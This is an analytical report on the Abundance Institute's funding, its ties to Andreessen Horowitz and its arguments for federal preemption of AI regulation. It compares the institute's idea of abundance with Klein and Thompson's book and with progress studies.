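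There is no known payment to the institute from Andreessen Horowitz, its founders or any other technology company, and no known document ties it to Leading the Future or Build American AI. Such payments can't be ruled out, because some of the institute's donors, and those of Stand Together Trust, remain undisclosed. The institute and Andreessen Horowitz do agree on Cruz's plan, and Chilson and Smith's 2025 comment for the institute cites a policy paper that Matt Perault wrote for the firm.

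The institute's defenders can reply that its staff held these views before the AI industry started spending heavily on politics, and the dates mostly support this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 2018 | Koopman directs technology policy at Mercatus |
| November 2022 | Chilson and Thierer publish their paper against "algorithmic fairness" rules |
| 2024 | The institute opens, with most of its money apparently from Stand Together Trust |
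| February 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz publishes Perault's paper on the roles of Congress and the states |
| March 2025 | Chilson and Smith ask for preemption and cite both papers |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches |
| September 2025 | The institute and Andreessen Horowitz both support Cruz's plan |

Chilson was arguing against AI regulation almost three years before Leading the Future existed, so its money cannot be why he took that position. This argument is weaker on preemption, because the earliest known request for it from the institute's staff dates from March 2025, a month after the Andreessen Horowitz paper. The staff may have drawn on that paper, or they may have reached the same view independently and cited it as support, as policy writers normally do. An earlier statement by Koopman or Chilson in favour of preemption would help to settle this.

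The dates also don't rule out a subtler version of the charge, that donors pick people who already agree with them and pay for them to be heard, without changing anyone's mind. Stand Together Trust's grant fits this version well, though the Trust is a grant-maker with a modest AI investment, not a technology company.

Koopman says the institute speaks for "the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet", according to the University of Utah. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that it works for today's largest companies, but a weaker one to the suspicion that it works for a venture capital firm, which makes its money by funding new companies. Some of the institute's proposals would also help large companies right away, such as limiting the liability of developers of general-purpose models, which would benefit OpenAI and Google at least as much as a future startup.

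The industry is also divided. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, which wants stronger safeguards than Leading the Future does. Yet when the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, Chilson and Thierer criticised the restriction. Their criticism is some evidence that they were acting on principle, because people working on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz would have had less reason to defend a company that funds the other side. However, every AI company would gain if such restrictions were harder to impose.

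## What "abundance" means to the institute, to Klein and Thompson, and to progress studies

"Abundance" is also the name of a political movement much larger than the institute, with its own bestselling book and annual conference. Most Americans who know the word as a political term know it from that book, *Abundance*, published in March 2025 by Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, and Derek Thompson, then a writer at The Atlantic. The book sets out the abundance agenda, which is to remove obstacles to science and to building housing, energy and infrastructure. The institute opened almost a year before the book came out, so it did not take its name from it.

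### Where the word came from

In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published an essay in The Atlantic calling for a new field that would study why progress happens and how to speed it up. They named it progress studies. Cowen runs Emergent Ventures, a grant programme at the Mercatus Center, where Koopman used to work.

Thompson coined the term "abundance agenda" in the same magazine in 2022. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will Anyone Vote for Abundance?* (2024), the idea soon spread into "a network of new think tanks, conferences, and newsletters". Thompson told Publishers Weekly that he first had mainly medical supplies, housing and energy in mind, and extended the idea across science and technology while reporting for the book.

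The institute opened in the spring of 2024, two years after Thompson's essay. Its founders could have taken the word "abundance" from him or from other sources. Marc Andreessen gave abundance a chapter in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", as The New Republic notes. For much of the last century, the left used the word to stand for sharing wealth more equally, according to the Revolving Door Project's *All About Abundance* (2025).

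The Abundance Institute does not appear to have explained publicly why it chose its name. On a November 2024 copy of its website, it warned that fear of technology "risks denying humans an abundant future". A newsletter from Discourse Magazine, a Mercatus publication, credits Thompson with the phrase and presents abundance as the optimist's answer to pessimism. The institute uses the word in the same way, but this is only weak evidence of where its founders got it.

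The institute's staff used the word "abundance" before the book came out. In October 2024, Smith and Koopman (2024) wrote that "the path to prosperity runs through energy abundance", and Koopman gave an interview that month for the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Removing barriers to abundance with Chris Koopman*.

No review of the book by anyone at the institute has turned up either. The closest is a Deseret News (2025) article about the book, in which Koopman called Utah "a blueprint for what an abundance agenda looks like in practice" and said he had moved there in 2018 because of "Utah's focus on abundance". Thompson had not yet coined his phrase in 2018, so Koopman was probably using a newer word for an older interest. He did not say whether he agreed with the book.

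### What is scarce, and why

| | Abundance Institute | Klein and Thompson | Progress studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | New technologies, starting with AI and energy | Housing, infrastructure, clean energy, science | Progress in general |
| Main obstacle | Fear, and the rules it produces | Rules and procedures, many of them liberals' own | A question for research |
| Government's job | Clear the way early | Clear the way, and also build and fund | Disputed among its members |

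Klein and Thompson's thesis is that "we need to build and invent more of what we need", as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Poverty of Progressive Abundance* (2025). They call today's shortages "chosen scarcity". In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025), Klein gave Cowen the example of a single public toilet that San Francisco planned to build for $1.7 million in a park that already had the plumbing. Klein looked into the price and found seven to nine agencies, rounds of public comment, and rules on grants and contracts that had piled up without anyone asking for them. He calls this drift and distinguishes it from rules that people want, such as those that let neighbours block an apartment building.

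The institute's explanation is fear. Its website opened with "Fear is costing us our future", and Koopman told the University of Utah that "pessimism is a choice". This explains some things well. Even in housing, which is not among the institute's stated priorities, the Utah governor's adviser Steve Waldrip told Deseret News that fear of change was the biggest obstacle to building. But fear does not explain the price of the San Francisco toilet. A campaign for optimism would have done little to lower it, and someone would still have had to go through the procurement rules and repeal them.

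Calling opponents fearful also doesn't settle whether they are right. Klein and Thompson mostly write about things with familiar risks, such as houses and trains, so they can more safely treat delay as waste than the institute can with AI, whose risks are still disputed.

Progress studies starts by asking why some societies invent more than others. J. Storrs Hall, whom the institute listed as a fellow in 2024, offers one answer in *Where Is My Flying Car?* According to Klein, Hall argues that countries stagnate partly because they no longer have to fear invasion by more successful neighbours. Klein thinks this theory predicts poorly because the United States faces little threat of invasion and is dynamic, while countries that have fought wars for decades often are not.

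### What government should do

"We believe in taxing and spending," Thompson says of himself and Klein in *ABUNDANCE! With Ezra Klein*. Klein's favourite example is Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme for COVID-19 vaccines, in which the government sped up research, looked for bottlenecks such as a shortage of vials, and gave the vaccine to everyone free. Deregulation alone would not achieve this, nor would it achieve Klein's other aims, which are to bring work back from contractors into government and to give officials more power to hire, fire and make decisions.

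The institute says much less about what government should build. One of its four stated methods is to "shape public policies before emerging technologies go mainstream", which in practice has mostly meant arguing against new restrictions. It goes further on energy. In a 2024 article, Smith and Koopman praised Operation Gigawatt, Utah's plan to double its power production within a decade, and asked for policies that promote investment as well as lighter regulation. The plan involves some public money, including $8.5 million to prepare nuclear sites. So on energy the institute is closer to Klein and Thompson than its talk of optimism suggests. It does not work on health insurance or welfare, where it would probably disagree with them widely.

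People in progress studies disagree about the role of the state. Klein describes Cowen's position as "state capacity libertarianism", roughly the view that government should be limited but good at what it does. The Institute for Progress is a Washington think tank that grew out of this movement. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that helped found it, says the think tank has worked with the National Science Foundation to test new ways of funding risky research. This work aims to spend public money better, and doesn't involve removing regulation.

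Cowen called Klein's book one of the most important of the year, then asked him why a "true abundance agenda" wouldn't abolish Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, and spend the money on science and birth subsidies. Cowen said this could never happen, so the question was more a test than a proposal. Klein replied that he cares about equity, and that abundance is "not just a relentless expansion of supply". He values growth as a means to things liberals already want. Someone who values growth mainly for its own sake, or who trusts it to help everyone eventually, has less reason to reject the trade-off Cowen described.

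They also disagreed about how government should prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Cowen thought layoffs should come early. Klein expected AI to first produce large numbers of new things, such as promising drugs, and said the agencies that test them would need to grow.

### Permits and power for data centres

The institute, Klein and Thompson, and progress studies agree most on permitting. Koopman complains that new power plants take five to 15 years to get permits. The Institute for Progress wants much faster environmental permits for the power plants that AI will need. In an interview quoted by the Revolving Door Project, Thompson said AI's demand for power could be "the horse that pulls the cart of permitting reform for clean energy".

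The words "for clean energy" mark a difference between Thompson and the Abundance Institute. Thompson was dismayed that the White House was trying to gut the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidises clean power. Chilson and Smith asked for faster permits for every energy source, and the Institute for Progress similarly favours an "all of the above" strategy that includes gas pipelines. Smith also wrote an article with Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, "Abundance, Not Additionality, Will Meet the Energy Demands of AI". Additionality is the principle that a data centre should pay for new clean power that nobody would otherwise have built. The Abundance Institute would therefore count a gas plant that opened quickly as a success, while Thompson would consider it a compromise at best.

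The New Republic objects that the data-centre boom undermines the whole abundance argument. Companies are building enormous projects quickly, so America evidently can build, and neighbours are resisting with the same hearings, air-quality rules and lawsuits that abundance writers want to limit. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI started running a data centre without going through permitting, and more than a dozen local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements. The magazine concedes that housing, power lines and data centres face different rules, so one can boom while another stalls.

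Klein accepts a good part of this. He told Cowen that the objection that troubles him most is that abundance "does not know what to do about the question of voice", meaning the right of citizens to object. His partial answer is that objectors are unrepresentative, because a street's current residents come to the hearing but the people who would have lived in the new building do not. This answer works for housing but is much weaker for data centres, because many of the benefits go to users and shareholders elsewhere while the neighbours get the noise and fumes. Nearly all the ballot measures of November 2026 also went against data centres, which makes it hard to argue that only an unrepresentative few object.

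### A state AI safety law

The institute would rather have one light national rule than a state law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it explains why in its coalition letters. By June 2026, however, Chilson was willing to accept a federal framework for the safety of such models.

Neither Klein nor Thompson appears to have commented on such laws or on preemption of AI laws. A reviewer quoted in the Revolving Door Project's *Key Quotations from Critical Reviews of Abundance* (2025) observes that many abundance arguments rest on preemption, in the sense of moving a decision up to the level of government best able to coordinate people. In housing, a state overrules a suburb because the suburb's refusal to allow new homes hurts people who can't vote there. The institute's allies make a similar complaint about California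 setting AI rules for the whole country. But an AI accident would also cross state lines, so the same argument supports a strict federal safety law just as well as a light one.

Klein's other remarks lean towards caution. He told Cowen that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, already matters for present systems, and that AI would make it much easier to scam people just as the government was firing the officials who pursued scams. Someone with those worries might well support incident reporting, though not necessarily a different version in each state.

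Supporters of progress studies would ask whether the law slows useful research more than the accidents it prevents would slow it. That is hard to measure before an accident, and the movement has no agreed answer.

A group's use of the word "abundance" is a poor guide to its view of AI regulation. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, launched a $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund in 2025, with half the money coming from Collison, according to The New Republic. It is also one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organising group, joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes preemption, in endorsing more money for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses the federal AI safety body. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the stage at the 2025 conference, answered "We want nothing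 to do with that" when asked what the abundance line on AI was.

### Conferences and shared people

The institute's clearest link to progress studies is Eli Dourado, previously a senior research fellow at Mercatus. The institute's website listed him as chief economist in November 2024, but it is unclear whether he still holds the post. In the Foresight Institute podcast episode *Eli Dourado, Abundance Institute*, he discusses how to speed up growth through reforms in health, housing, energy and transport, a wider range of subjects than the institute works on.

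The American Prospect reported that the institute's chief economist, presumably Dourado, spoke at the first Abundance Conference in October 2024. The sponsors were Open Philanthropy, Arnold Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy and Stand Together, whose network provided most of the institute's apparent income that year. There is no evidence that the network arranged the invitation, and an economist who works on growth was an obvious choice of speaker.

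The second conference, in September 2025, was larger, with 15 co-hosts, nine sponsors and more than 600 people, according to Trembath (2025), who helped to organise both. Klein, Thompson and Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, were the main speakers. Dean Ball, the former White House AI adviser, also spoke. One sponsor was the Chamber of Progress, which describes its work as part of a growing abundance movement. No available source lists the institute as a host or sponsor of either conference.

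Smith's article with Trembath is better evidence than attendance, because co-authors have to agree on the text. It directly links the institute's energy work to one of the movement's organisers.

The institute's link to Klein and Thompson themselves is thin. Thompson told Deseret News that Cox represents the "abundance faction" of the Republican Party, and the same article quotes Koopman praising Utah, but the reporter put their remarks together. Thompson was praising the governor, chiefly for his attention to housing, and he also said that abundance Republicans and abundance Democrats have different goals. Cox's energy plan, which the institute admires, began after a data-centre developer made a request for power that Cox considered "crazy", according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

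Kevin Frazier was one of two people who interviewed Thompson on a podcast that month, *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order* (DiResta, Frazier and colleagues, 2025). Frazier appeared as a law fellow at the University of Texas and became a senior fellow at the institute only later, so the interview was not a contact between Thompson and the institute.

The institute's 2024 list of fellows includes Matt Perault, then at the University of North Carolina. He wrote the Andreessen Horowitz paper that Chilson and Smith cited in March 2025, so they were citing a recent, and perhaps current, fellow of their own institute. This is the most direct personal tie yet found between the institute and the firm. It makes it more likely that the two shared ideas about preemption, but it doesn't show who had them first, and it is not evidence of any payment.

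### One network, or several?

The Revolving Door Project argues that these groups form a single network funded by wealthy donors. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, one of its researchers, made the case in The American Prospect in November 2024 and called abundance "neoliberalism repackaged for a post-neoliberal world". Gyauch-Lewis traced the conference's hosts and sponsors to money from Charles Koch, the technology industry and the former energy trader John Arnold.

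In a short passage on the institute, the article says that almost all its staff came from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, and that the Koch and Huntsman foundations paid to establish that centre. At least four of the 11 staff on the institute's 2024 website, Koopman, Chilson, Dourado and Smith, had worked there. The article also mentions membership of the State Policy Network, an association of conservative think tanks, but doesn't make clear whether the member is the institute or the centre.

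Jeff Hauser, director of the Revolving Door Project, said in the project's *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025) that since Klein and Thompson's book came out, groups with an interest in deregulation had rushed to attach their "stale political agenda" to a fashionable idea. This doesn't fit the Abundance Institute, which had its name before the book came out.

At the 2025 conference, Trembath answered, "We were not herded and orchestrated: we found each other." He pointed out that the Breakthrough Institute was almost 20 years old, that the Federation of American Scientists, another host, was 80, and that housing activists had been at work for over a decade. The Abundance Institute is a poor example for his case because it was new and apparently dependent on one trust. Its staff's opinions support him better, since they predate the movement by years.

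The New Republic replied that a grassroots movement has a mass membership, so donors, think-tank staff and politicians finding one another does not count as "bottom-up". That seems right, but the objection is only about the word. People can find each other without being told to and still depend on a few rich donors for money. In *The Abundance Challenge*, the environmental writer Revkin (2025) said he was more interested in the ideas than in who was paying. That is a sensible way to judge a proposal, but it doesn't help in working out who is connected to whom.

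The institute is easily confused with the Abundance Network, a separate organisation. *New Documents Detail Nine Figure Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2025) describes a document that claims $260 million a year for the network from Arnold, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer. No known document shows any of that money going to the institute.

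The evidence points to a loose network in which some of the same funders, speakers and authors appear repeatedly. The institute belongs to it through Stand Together, Dourado and Smith. The evidence does not support the claim that anyone directs the whole network. In its own newsletter, the Revolving Door Project complains that the movement is so broad that it is incoherent, and quotes Inclusive Abundance admitting that clearer priorities might bring out disagreements among its members.

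Brink Lindsey of the Niskanen Center, a think tank that co-hosted the first conference, describes a "more right-coded 'progress' movement" that has grown alongside the abundance movement and offers similar solutions. The institute fits that description better than it does Klein and Thompson's liberalism.
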